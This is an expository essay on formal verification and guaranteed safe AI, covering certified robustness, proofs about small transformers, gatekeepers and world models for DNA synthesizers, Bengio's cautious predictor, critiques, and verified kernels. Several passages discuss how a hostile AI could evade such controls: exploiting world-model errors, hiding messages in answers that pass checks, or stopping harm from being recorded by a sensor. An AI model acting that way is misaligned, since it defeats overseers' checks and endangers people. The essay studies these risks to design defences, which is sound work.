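Bounding methods have to follow the calculation through every layer. *Randomized smoothing* only requires running the network, whatever its size. An operator makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel value, runs the classifier on each copy and takes the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. This vote amounts to a new classifier, and in 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how stable it is. If label A comes up with probability at least p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B, the vote gives A for every picture closer to the original than

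R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a bell curve is below the point z standard deviations above the mean. Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The formula comes from a worst case. Changing the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies. A's probability falls most when the boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift, with A on the side the cloud is leaving. A shift of length d then lowers A's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), and raises the runner-up's to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). The two are equal when d = R, so A remains more probable for any smaller shift.

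If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. In a 28 × 28 greyscale picture, this radius allows a change of just under 0.64 to one pixel, or of about 0.023 to each of the 784 pixels, which is roughly six of the 256 shades. VGG-16 takes pictures with 150,528 colour values, so the same radius, spread evenly, allows a change of less than half a shade to each value.

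The operator has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of error. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get label A, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is above 0.9999, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A larger σ would extend the radius, but more noise hides more of the picture. The guarantee covers only the vote, so the operator has to run the network many times for each picture.

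### Certified accuracy beside ordinary accuracy

Engineers can also train a network so that bounding methods work well on it. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no permitted change alters the label. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six classifiers, which he describes as state of the art for certified robustness, and allowed α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per picture. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200.

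| Pictures | Permitted change per colour value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
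| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Networks trained for certified robustness are much less accurate than networks trained without this aim, which routinely label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The changes in the table are also small, at most eight steps on a scale of 255. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on how robust a network is. In the first two rows, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every undecided picture were stable, it would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. Nobody knows which of the two is more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on the undecided pictures.

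### Controllers and cameras

A drone's controller acts many times a second, so a proof about one output doesn't establish where the drone will be a minute later. Control engineers use functions of the drone's state (its position, tilt and speed) to turn a claim about unlimited time into a claim about a single step. A *Lyapunov function* is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If a controller halves the distance x to the target each second, x² is a Lyapunov function because it falls by three-quarters each second. A *barrier function* is negative in every unsafe state and non-negative in every starting state, and no step takes it from a non-negative value to a negative one, so the system can never reach an unsafe state.

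Finding such a function by hand is hard for complicated systems, so researchers train one network as the controller and another as the certificate, then use a verifier to check the one-step conditions at every state in a region. The check is valid however the certificate was produced. One set of problems in the 2026 competition involved a drone flying in a vertical plane. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, proving 68 and refuting 12, while no other verifier solved more than nine. In these problems, a small network trained to approximate the physics computes the drone's motion, so a proof applies to a real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

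People can also derive the condition by hand and use it to restrain a learned controller. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes a car that learns to drive towards a fixed obstacle. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second squared, but slopes and wind can reduce this to 5. It then needs up to 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Suppose it can also accelerate by 2 metres per second squared, or 3 with a following wind, and makes a new decision every second. Before allowing the car to accelerate, a monitor program calculates the worst case. The car would cover 21.5 metres in that second and reach 23 metres per second, from which it would need another 52.9 metres to stop. The monitor therefore permits acceleration only if the obstacle is more than 74.4 metres away.

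Fulton and Platzer have a machine-checked proof that a car restricted in this way never hits the obstacle, whichever permitted actions the learning algorithm picks. The proof assumes that the equations of motion are accurate, which they wouldn't be on ice. A second monitor detects such mismatches, and the algorithm then tries to steer the car back to conditions that the equations describe, but without a guarantee.

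The monitor also needs the obstacle's position, which in a real car may come from a camera and a neural network. Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, handles this with *perception contracts*, explained in Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). His team first proves the controller safe assuming perfect perception. They then work out how much perception error the system can tolerate and prove that it remains safe within that limit. For example, if a thermostat switches the heater off at any reading above 21 degrees and its sensor is never wrong by more than one degree, the heater will be off whenever the room is above 22.

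A contract of this kind concerns only the error in a measured distance or angle, so no one has to define a lane marking or a runway in terms of pixels. Mitra's guarantee that the network meets the contract is statistical, so part of the safety argument rests on data and can fail in fog or glare that the data didn't include. His team has applied the method to lane tracking and aircraft landing. In early 2024 the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing it for landing drones on aircraft carriers, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft.

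### Compact proofs about small transformers

Stability proofs cover the neighbourhood of one input at a time. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted to guarantee a model's accuracy over all its inputs. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's numbers, what algorithm it carries out. They reasoned that understanding the algorithm would allow a much shorter proof.

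Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and about 8,300 parameters, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models learned a simple algorithm. A transformer's *attention* decides how much weight each item in the input gets, and these models gave each number about 3.4 times the weight of the next smaller integer. They then copied the number with the most weight to the output.

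Checking all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. A second proof, which uses part of the explanation, splits the model into separate paths and checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model is right on all the sequences of this type related to a given input, it is also right on that input. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. Proofs that rely more heavily on the explanation take about 2²¹ operations, but the best of these in the main comparison guarantees only 70.2%.

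The guarantee weakens because the explanation leaves out part of the model. That part looks like noise, and a proof has to assume that the noise always does as much damage as possible. Gross and colleagues found that these worst cases compound from one component to the next until the bound is *vacuous*, meaning too weak to be useful. Some of their shorter proofs guarantee an accuracy of only about 0.0003% for models that are almost never wrong. They identify this looseness, which also appeared in the heater example, as the main obstacle to proofs about larger models.

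Later work has confirmed the idea but has not removed the obstacle. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that a more detailed explanation of networks trained on an algebra task gives a tighter bound for the same length of proof. The 2026 paper tries to automate the procedure, which previously required people to write a proof by hand for each model and task. It uses a *crosscoder*, a tool trained to describe a model's internal activity at many layers as combinations of a shared set of features. The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The bounds were informative within a single layer of one type, but vacuous for the full model.

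### How far proofs reach into language models

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, fewer than VGG-16, so size is not the only difficulty. The outputs of transformers are also harder to bound, and it is less clear what to prove about them. Slightly brightening a pixel leaves a picture looking the same to a person, but there is no equivalent change to a sentence.

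The safeNLP problems work around this by using rewordings of sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turned each rewording into a list of numbers, and the test was whether a small classifier gives the same label everywhere in the smallest box containing those lists. It did in 418 of 1,080 cases. The proof starts from the lists of numbers, so it doesn't cover the language model. A new rewording could fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

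*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies a similar method to guardrail classifiers, which are meant to catch harmful requests. For a classifier built on GPT-2, the verifier found counterexamples to the claim that the classifier catches everything in a region of harmful inputs. The paper therefore also gives the probability that the certificate covers an input drawn from a statistical model of known harmful inputs. At the standard threshold, this is 90% for the GPT-2 classifier, 80% for one built on the much larger Llama-3.1-8B, and 55% for one built on BERT, an older language model. A stricter threshold raises BERT's figure to 100%, though stricter thresholds generally block more harmless requests too. New kinds of attack may not fit the statistical model, so these percentages may not apply to them.

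Other researchers prove statements about parts of a language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that a finding about attention in the first two layers of GPT-2 for one input also holds for inputs close to it. Each layer was tested on five text samples. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks whether a *circuit*, a small part of a transformer responsible for one task, makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a stated set. The paper states that it does not aim to verify whole language models.

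Verifiers have mostly proven that a label stays the same when an input changes slightly, or that a vehicle or controller stays within limits that engineers can write in metres or degrees. Neither kind of proof shows that a system is harmless. A stable label may be wrong, and a chatbot that gave the same dangerous answer to every rewording of a question would pass a stability check. To prove more than stability, someone would have to write down which answers are dangerous.

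## Guaranteed safe AI: world model, specification and verifier

Verifiers cannot yet handle a large language model, but they can check each action the model proposes before a machine carries it out. This is the main idea of guaranteed safe AI, which usually involves proving properties of a network's outputs without explaining how the network works inside.

### A gatekeeper for an untrusted AI

In the scheme that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023, an untrusted AI may suggest any action but must supply a formal proof that the action meets a specification. A small trusted program, which Omohundro calls a *gatekeeper*, checks the proof, and the machine acts only if every step is valid. Nobody has to understand the AI or know its goals, because an invalid proof fails the check no matter who wrote it.

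Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of the DNA synthesizer, a machine that makes strands of DNA to order. The user enters a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four chemical units of DNA, and the machine joins the units in that order. Medical researchers rely on these strands, but someone could also order parts of a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesizers to run only with a proof of safety.

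The simplest version uses a list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The specification is that the machine makes only sequences on the list. When an AI places an order, it sends the sequence and its position on the list, say entry 4,127, and that position serves as the proof. The gatekeeper looks up entry 4,127 and compares the two sequences letter by letter. For a strand of 1,000 letters, this takes a fraction of a second, even if the AI spent weeks choosing the order. Other specifications need much longer proofs.

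The engineers also have to prove that the gatekeeper's code never releases an unlisted sequence, and that no order can reach the machine by another route. The second proof depends on the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that physically enforce the rule and erase their cryptographic keys if their sensors detect tampering.

A list of forbidden sequences would block less legitimate work than a list of approved ones, but it would be less safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that a guardrail between an AI agent and a computer cannot use a finite blacklist to block every program with a given non-trivial dangerous behaviour, because infinitely many programs share it. The number of DNA orders of limited length is finite, but there are about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of just 200 letters, and nobody knows which of them are dangerous. A harmful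 sequence that the experts overlooked would get past a blacklist but not past a list of approved sequences. However, with an approved list, the synthesizer refuses every harmless new sequence until the board has considered it.

Tegmark and Omohundro's other route is to replace the network with verified code. Tegmark describes a small demonstration in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool turned what the network had learned into a Python program. They then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data. This is a real proof about learned knowledge, but addition has an exact definition that everyone accepts, and most of what people want from AI has no such definition.

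### The three parts

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, brought this scheme and several others under one definition. Tegmark, Omohundro and Bengio are among the paper's 17 authors. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a *world model*, a *safety specification* and a *verifier* produce together. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The definition sets three conditions:

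1. The specification expresses the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after public deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.
3. The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification, and where feasible it errs on the side of caution.

In the formal version, a policy π is the rule the AI uses to choose actions, based on what it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

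The model returns a set of distributions because the modeller may not know the odds of some events. For example, nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a technician will load the wrong bottle into a synthesizer. The model can allow for both the right bottle and the wrong one, and the verifier has to show that the machine is safe either way.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two examples from DNA synthesis, of very different difficulty. They count a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the "low-hanging fruit". Later they describe a "bioengineering agent" that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit.

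| | Synthesizer with an approved list | AI that judges any sequence |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How software, valves and chemicals turn an order into a strand | How molecular structure causes disease |
| Specification | The machine makes only sequences on the list | Reject sequences that could help to harm people, accept beneficial ones |
| What the proof covers | The software releases no unlisted order, and the strand matches the order within a stated error rate | The risk from each accepted sequence is below the limit |
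| What it leaves out | Mistakes by the board, later uses of the strands, other machines | Any biology that is missing from the model |

The paper also ranks ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
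| 1 | Opaque simulator, learned from data | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proven to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with learned components for human concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
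| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using internal states too |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Estimate that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Level 6, searching likely failures first |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known error after a finite time |
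| 9 | | | Sound limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues say strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The synthesizer with an approved list could reach level 9, but its specification is only at level 3. A high verifier level therefore doesn't mean the system is safe in any broad sense.

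The broader specifications are hard to write. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a normal baseline and some alternative would have led to a better outcome. They admit that applying this definition in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly". A simpler stand-in for harm may fail when an AI optimizes for it. For example, if the specification measured danger by resemblance to known pathogens, an AI that searched hard for acceptable orders might find dangerous sequences that resemble none of them.

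### What the verifier can guarantee

Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She points out that a guarantee need not be a claim of certainty, and distinguishes three kinds:

- A *yes-or-no proof* settles whether a statement is true. For the synthesizer, the statement might be that the machine never starts an unlisted order.
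- A *sound bound* proves that a probability cannot exceed some figure, such as a one-in-a-million chance that a strand differs from its order.
- A *convergent estimate* gets closer to the right figure as the computer spends more time on it. A computer might estimate the risk from a new sequence by simulating more and more cases. Until it has run for long enough, the estimate may be far too low, because the simulations may not have reached a rare but deadly case.

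All three depend on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of its errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proven safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a synthesizer that handles 100 orders a day, with ε at one in 10,000 per order, the figures are:

- after one day (n = 100), 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.990
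- after 100 days (n = 10,000), 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

The guarantee falls from 99% to 37%, even though nobody has found a mistake in the proof. To keep it at 99% for 100 days, the engineers would need a model about a hundred times more reliable, with ε near one in a million.

These figures are lower limits, and the machine may be much safer, since many errors in a model do no harm. But ε also has to hold for whatever the AI orders. Engineers could measure how often the model was wrong about last year's orders, but a hostile AI would look for the orders on which the model is wrong most often, so last year's error rate could be far too low.

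### Bengio's cautious predictor

An AI that judges any sequence needs a world model that nobody knows how to write by hand. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning many candidate theories from data and relying on one that is both plausible and pessimistic. A theory's plausibility is its *posterior probability*, which is proportional to its probability before the data arrived times the probability it gave to the data.

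Suppose that three theories make different predictions about a new DNA sequence:

| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The average prediction, weighted by plausibility, is the sum of the products, about 2.8%. That could be far too low if one of the less plausible theories is true. Relying on the most pessimistic theory would be safe, but it would block almost everything, because some theory nearly always predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues use the estimate from the theory with the largest product, which is B's 20%. With a 5% limit, their guardrail would refuse the order, while one that used the average would accept it.

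The proof assumes that the data have made the true theory the most plausible one. The chosen theory has the largest product of plausibility and predicted chance of harm, so its product is at least as large as the true theory's. Since the chosen theory is no more plausible than the true one, its predicted chance of harm must be at least as high. The estimate is therefore never below the real risk.

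If C is the true theory in the example, however, the real risk is 90% and the guardrail's estimate is only 20%. Bengio and colleagues prove that more data would eventually make the true theory the most plausible and keep it there, provided that the observations are independent and come from a single source, and that the true theory was among the candidates with a starting probability above zero. The theorem doesn't specify when this happens, and an operator can't tell from the estimate alone whether it has. The theorem also doesn't cover orders that an AI chooses one after another, because they aren't independent observations. The paper has a second result for such cases, but its bound holds only with some probability, and raising that probability generally loosens the bound.

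A clear advantage of the approach is that the developers don't have to write a definition of harm. They need a source of data about harm instead, which the paper leaves to future work. If the data come from something the AI can influence, such as a sensor, the AI might learn to prevent the harm from being recorded.

Bengio's current version, the Scientist AI, changes how the predictor is trained. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as combining intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act. They want to build a highly intelligent system with little goal-directedness and little means to act. In July 2026 Bengio's non-profit LawZero released a formal safety case for the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the design addresses the danger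 that systems trained to imitate people and optimise outcomes can become goal-directed without anyone intending it.

*AI Safety* (2026) explains the two main features of the Predictor's training. First, the Predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but training does not reward it for causing the change, so it has no incentive to manipulate anyone. Second, it treats a statement as evidence that someone made it. If a customer writes that an order is for vaccine research, the Predictor would record that the customer wrote this and estimate separately whether it is true.

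In this design the Predictor replaces the world model, and a guardrail that blocks actions with high predicted risk replaces the verifier. Nobody proves anything about an individual DNA order. The guarantee depends on the Predictor being accurate and on the training producing a network without aims of its own. The safety case supports the Predictor's accuracy with what it calls semantic and engineering assumptions. *AI Safety* also recommends independent verification and operational controls around the Predictor.

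### Proofs about models and facts about the world

Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes at length, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Anything researchers prove about an AI system and its surroundings will apply only to a simplified, uncertain representation of them. For example, engineers verified software for a Mars lander, but a defective transistor could still have made the computer fail.

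The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith raised this objection in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He argued that a proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, that both rest on a model of the world, and that no proof can compare that model with the world itself. His example was an American early-warning system that reported a massive Soviet missile attack in October 1960. Its radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon, which nobody had thought about when specifying the system, so a proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the false alarm.

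The philosopher James Fetzer made a related argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), which started a heated dispute among computer scientists. He argued that a proof can establish what an abstract program does, but only experience can show what a physical machine will do when it runs the program. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro writes that sceptics have resisted formal methods since Turing first proved properties of programs in 1949. He thinks the resistance peaked with a 1979 paper by three computer scientists, and he blames such attitudes for decades of insecure software.

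Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that the model can be vague as long as it is *sound*, meaning that it never excludes anything that could happen. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is accurate whether the real temperature is 20 or 45, and it is enough to prove that a part rated for 60 degrees will not overheat. ARIA, a British research funding agency, is paying for a modelling language that can express this kind of uncertainty.

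Her example of a useful simplification is less convincing. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the contact between ball and rubber, and the robot could beat most people. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified how large the simulation's errors can be, so the robot is evidence that a rough model can be useful, but not that it can be sound. Soundness also depends on the world, as Smith would have pointed out. Engineers have to check it by measurement, and the guarantee is only as reliable as those measurements.

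Ammann and Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a *runtime monitor*, which would compare the world model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup system if they differ. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library and attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, replied under Ammann's post that monitoring was an excellent idea but "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a ...". That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only while the world model matches reality, and the monitor checks whether it still does, as in Fulton and Platzer's car. But he has a point about the word "guaranteed", which suggests more than a conditional proof can provide.

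A monitor is also useful only if it detects the error in time and the machine has something safe to do next. A synthesizer can stop, but a car on a motorway needs a backup driver. If a mistake by the biosafety board led a synthesizer to make a dangerous strand, a monitor inside the synthesizer would not detect the danger, because the synthesizer would have made the strand correctly.

Dickson expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann answers that short periods can be enough. In one design, a powerful AI controls a system alongside a simple, trusted controller. Before each step, a verifier checks that the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety if it took over, which requires looking no more than a few steps ahead. If the AI's next step would make recovery impossible, the trusted controller takes over at once.

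This makes the proofs much easier, but errors still accumulate. If the synthesizer's operators renewed the proof every day using the same model, the chance that the model had been right throughout would fall to 37% after 100 days. Renewal helps only if the operators also correct the model. The design also needs harm to be reversible up to some point, which is true of a drifting drone but not of a virus that has left the laboratory.

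Dickson's last practical objection is that a buyer can't tell whether the synthesizer on the bench is the one the proof describes, since it may contain a hidden circuit or a manufacturing error. In response, Ammann proposes attaching cryptographic signatures to the proof and using hardware that reveals tampering. That can work, but somebody still has to trust the factory or inspect the machine.

### Moving the problem into biology

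In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part scheme requires someone to show that the world model matches reality. "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," he says. He would rather spend the time asking directly which dangers matter and why a system would or wouldn't cause them.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two answers to such objections. The first is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. This is a real advantage, but an explicit assumption can still be false. The second answer is that an AI capable of carrying out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This doesn't establish that people could read or check such a model, and Dalrymple and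 colleagues concede that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the model includes human behaviour.

For DNA synthesis, moving the problem helps when sequences must come from an approved list. The proof then deals with the software and hardware, while a board of experts judges which sequences are harmless, using methods they already have. If an AI judges any sequence instead, the world model has to predict which ones are harmless, and Dickson argues that no one can build such a model. As Ammann summarises his position, predicting whether a virus will make people ill would require simulating an entire body at the molecular level, starting from detailed measurements of its condition. Dalrymple and colleagues accept in a footnote that toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't supply.

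Ammann replies that a cautious test needs much less. She argues that we can guarantee a virus will not infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of cell membrane about 200 nanometres across. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require predicting how often a patient will cough or describing the patient completely.

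She answers the claim that only a full simulation would do, but she doesn't show that the smaller test is possible yet. She also says the wider system she builds on it is too hard for current capabilities. The test covers only infection, while the specification for the bioengineering agent includes toxic substances. Hatfield-Dodds thinks proving that DNA is safe for humans is far beyond current science. He says the proof would involve quantum chemistry and that much of the RNA in the human body is still unidentified. Cautious assumptions can't fully make up for these gaps. A sound model has to include the worst case for any protein whose function is unknown, and a verifier that uses the worst case for most proteins will reject most orders.

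Omohundro says the critics misread the example. He writes that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic system to decide which sequences are safe, and that they assumed an approved list. That proposal is sensible, but the claim that Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson attacked also appears in the papers. In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine AI that would make only designs "provably safe for humans", and the bioengineering agent appears in a paper that Omohundro co-wrote.

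### Narrow devices and general assistants

The case for narrow devices holds despite these objections. Engineers can specify exactly which orders a synthesizer may accept or which credentials open a computer, and they can test the few physical assumptions that remain. In messier settings, they can sometimes specify a device's conduct instead of the outcome. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* describes formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A car that follows them will not cause an accident as long as its sensors are right and other road users obey the law, although a reckless driver could still hit it. Simple verified code could keep an opaque driving network within these rules. Similarly, a synthesizer's maker could guarantee that the machine screens every order for misuse, without guaranteeing that the screening catches everything.

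AI agents that do office work fall between a synthesizer and a general assistant. Many of their guardrails use another language model to spot dangerous actions, which makes such actions less likely but can't rule them out. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) favours *symbolic guardrails*, which enforce exact rules, such as a rule that a customer-service agent can't refund more than the customer paid. Each guardrail covers a specific class of requirements, and according to the paper, it is unclear whether existing ones cover businesses' actual requirements.

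The proposal has no workable specification for general assistants. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that it is hard to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would avoid this problem, but would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain.

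A hostile AI could also use its freedom to choose an answer to hide messages or instructions in one that passes every check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. She would also accept a limit on how much information the AI's choice of answer can carry. Choosing freely among 1,024 approved DNA sequences conveys up to ten bits, which operators might tolerate. A page of advice has no single correct wording, and a limit strict enough to exclude hidden messages would leave little room for the advice.

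Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI also goes too far. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find it. They are right about whether a proof exists, but it may be too long for anyone to write down, so a system can be safe even though nobody has managed to prove it. A proven system can also fail if its model of the world omits something, as the early-warning system's designers omitted the moon. Ammann has a more modest aim, which is to handle AI that is too dangerous to deal with directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physics.

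Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe the approach as suited to closed, well-understood domains when discussing its feasibility, but as necessary for advanced AI in general when arguing that it matters. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection. Verified power grids, laboratories and computers would leave a rogue AI, or a person misusing one, with fewer ways to do damage. This is a good reason to build them, but a gatekeeper protects only the machines that have one, and someone could get around all the others by using a single synthesizer without one. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore require all makers of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the checks, so the protection would also depend on governments enforcing that rule everywhere.

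## What formal proof has delivered in practice

Guaranteed safe AI would depend on software that provably meets its specification. Engineers have written such software for decades, mostly in small pieces. Attackers and testers have looked for faults in some of it. Their results show what the proofs prevented and where systems still failed.

### A kernel and a helicopter

An operating system's *kernel* is the program that decides which parts of a computer every other program may use. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a machine-checked proof about a small kernel called seL4. They wrote an abstract description of how the kernel should respond to every request, then proved that its 8,700 lines of C code never do anything the description rules out. It follows that the kernel can't crash or write past the end of a block of memory, an error that many attacks start with.

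The proof is about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, nearly half of which went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Writing the kernel took about two person-years. At that rate, verifying ten million lines of code, fewer than Linux has, would take some 23,000 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to length.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, a few hundred lines of assembly code and the processor all worked correctly. The team later proved that the compiled program matches the C code, so the proof no longer relies on the compiler, but it still relies on the processor. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two ways of reading secrets by timing a processor's work. The seL4 theorems don't cover timing, so they remained true but offered no protection against such leaks.

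The American defence research agency DARPA tested whether proofs of this kind would stop an attacker. Its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Kathleen Fisher and two colleagues, who managed the programme in turn, described the results in 2017. The attacking team had six weeks with the quadcopter's full source code and found no security flaws. On the helicopter, the attackers started with complete control of an ordinary Linux system in one compartment of the mission computer, which is more access than an outsider would have. seL4 kept the compartments apart. The attackers' task was to break out and disrupt the flight. They could crash their own compartment but never got out of it.

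This is good evidence that a small verified component can contain a large untrusted one, as a gatekeeper would also have to do. But the evidence comes from testing, and a better team or a longer attempt might have succeeded in breaking out. The task was also easy to specify, because DARPA could say exactly what counted as leaving a compartment and did not have to define what would make the helicopter's decisions wise.

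### Faults outside the proofs

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified *distributed systems*, in which several computers share work and have to stay consistent. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. Eleven were in the thin layers of unverified code that connect the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, two were in the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

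A proof about such a system might assume that a saved file is always complete, which is false if the power fails halfway through saving. Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool to test these boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. So the proofs had worked, and they had also made the remaining faults easier to find, because testers knew to look at the boundaries.

The Mars lander that Dickson mentions carried the Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory appear to have verified a circuit, rather than software as he says. Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars* describes checks on the design for terrain-relative navigation, which compares camera pictures with a map during the descent. Siemens, which sells the verification tool, refers to "flight hardware". The tool explores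 every state that the design can reach under permitted inputs.

The article's title overstates what the checks covered. They could rule out certain design errors in one component, but they did not cover the parachute, the wind or the accuracy of the map. The landing succeeded, but a single success can't show how much the proof contributed and how much the simulations and tests did.

### AI and the cost of proof

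The main practical objection to formal proof used to be the labour it took, which AI has greatly reduced. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) reports that his own formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. He contrasts this with Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 that its AI had turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

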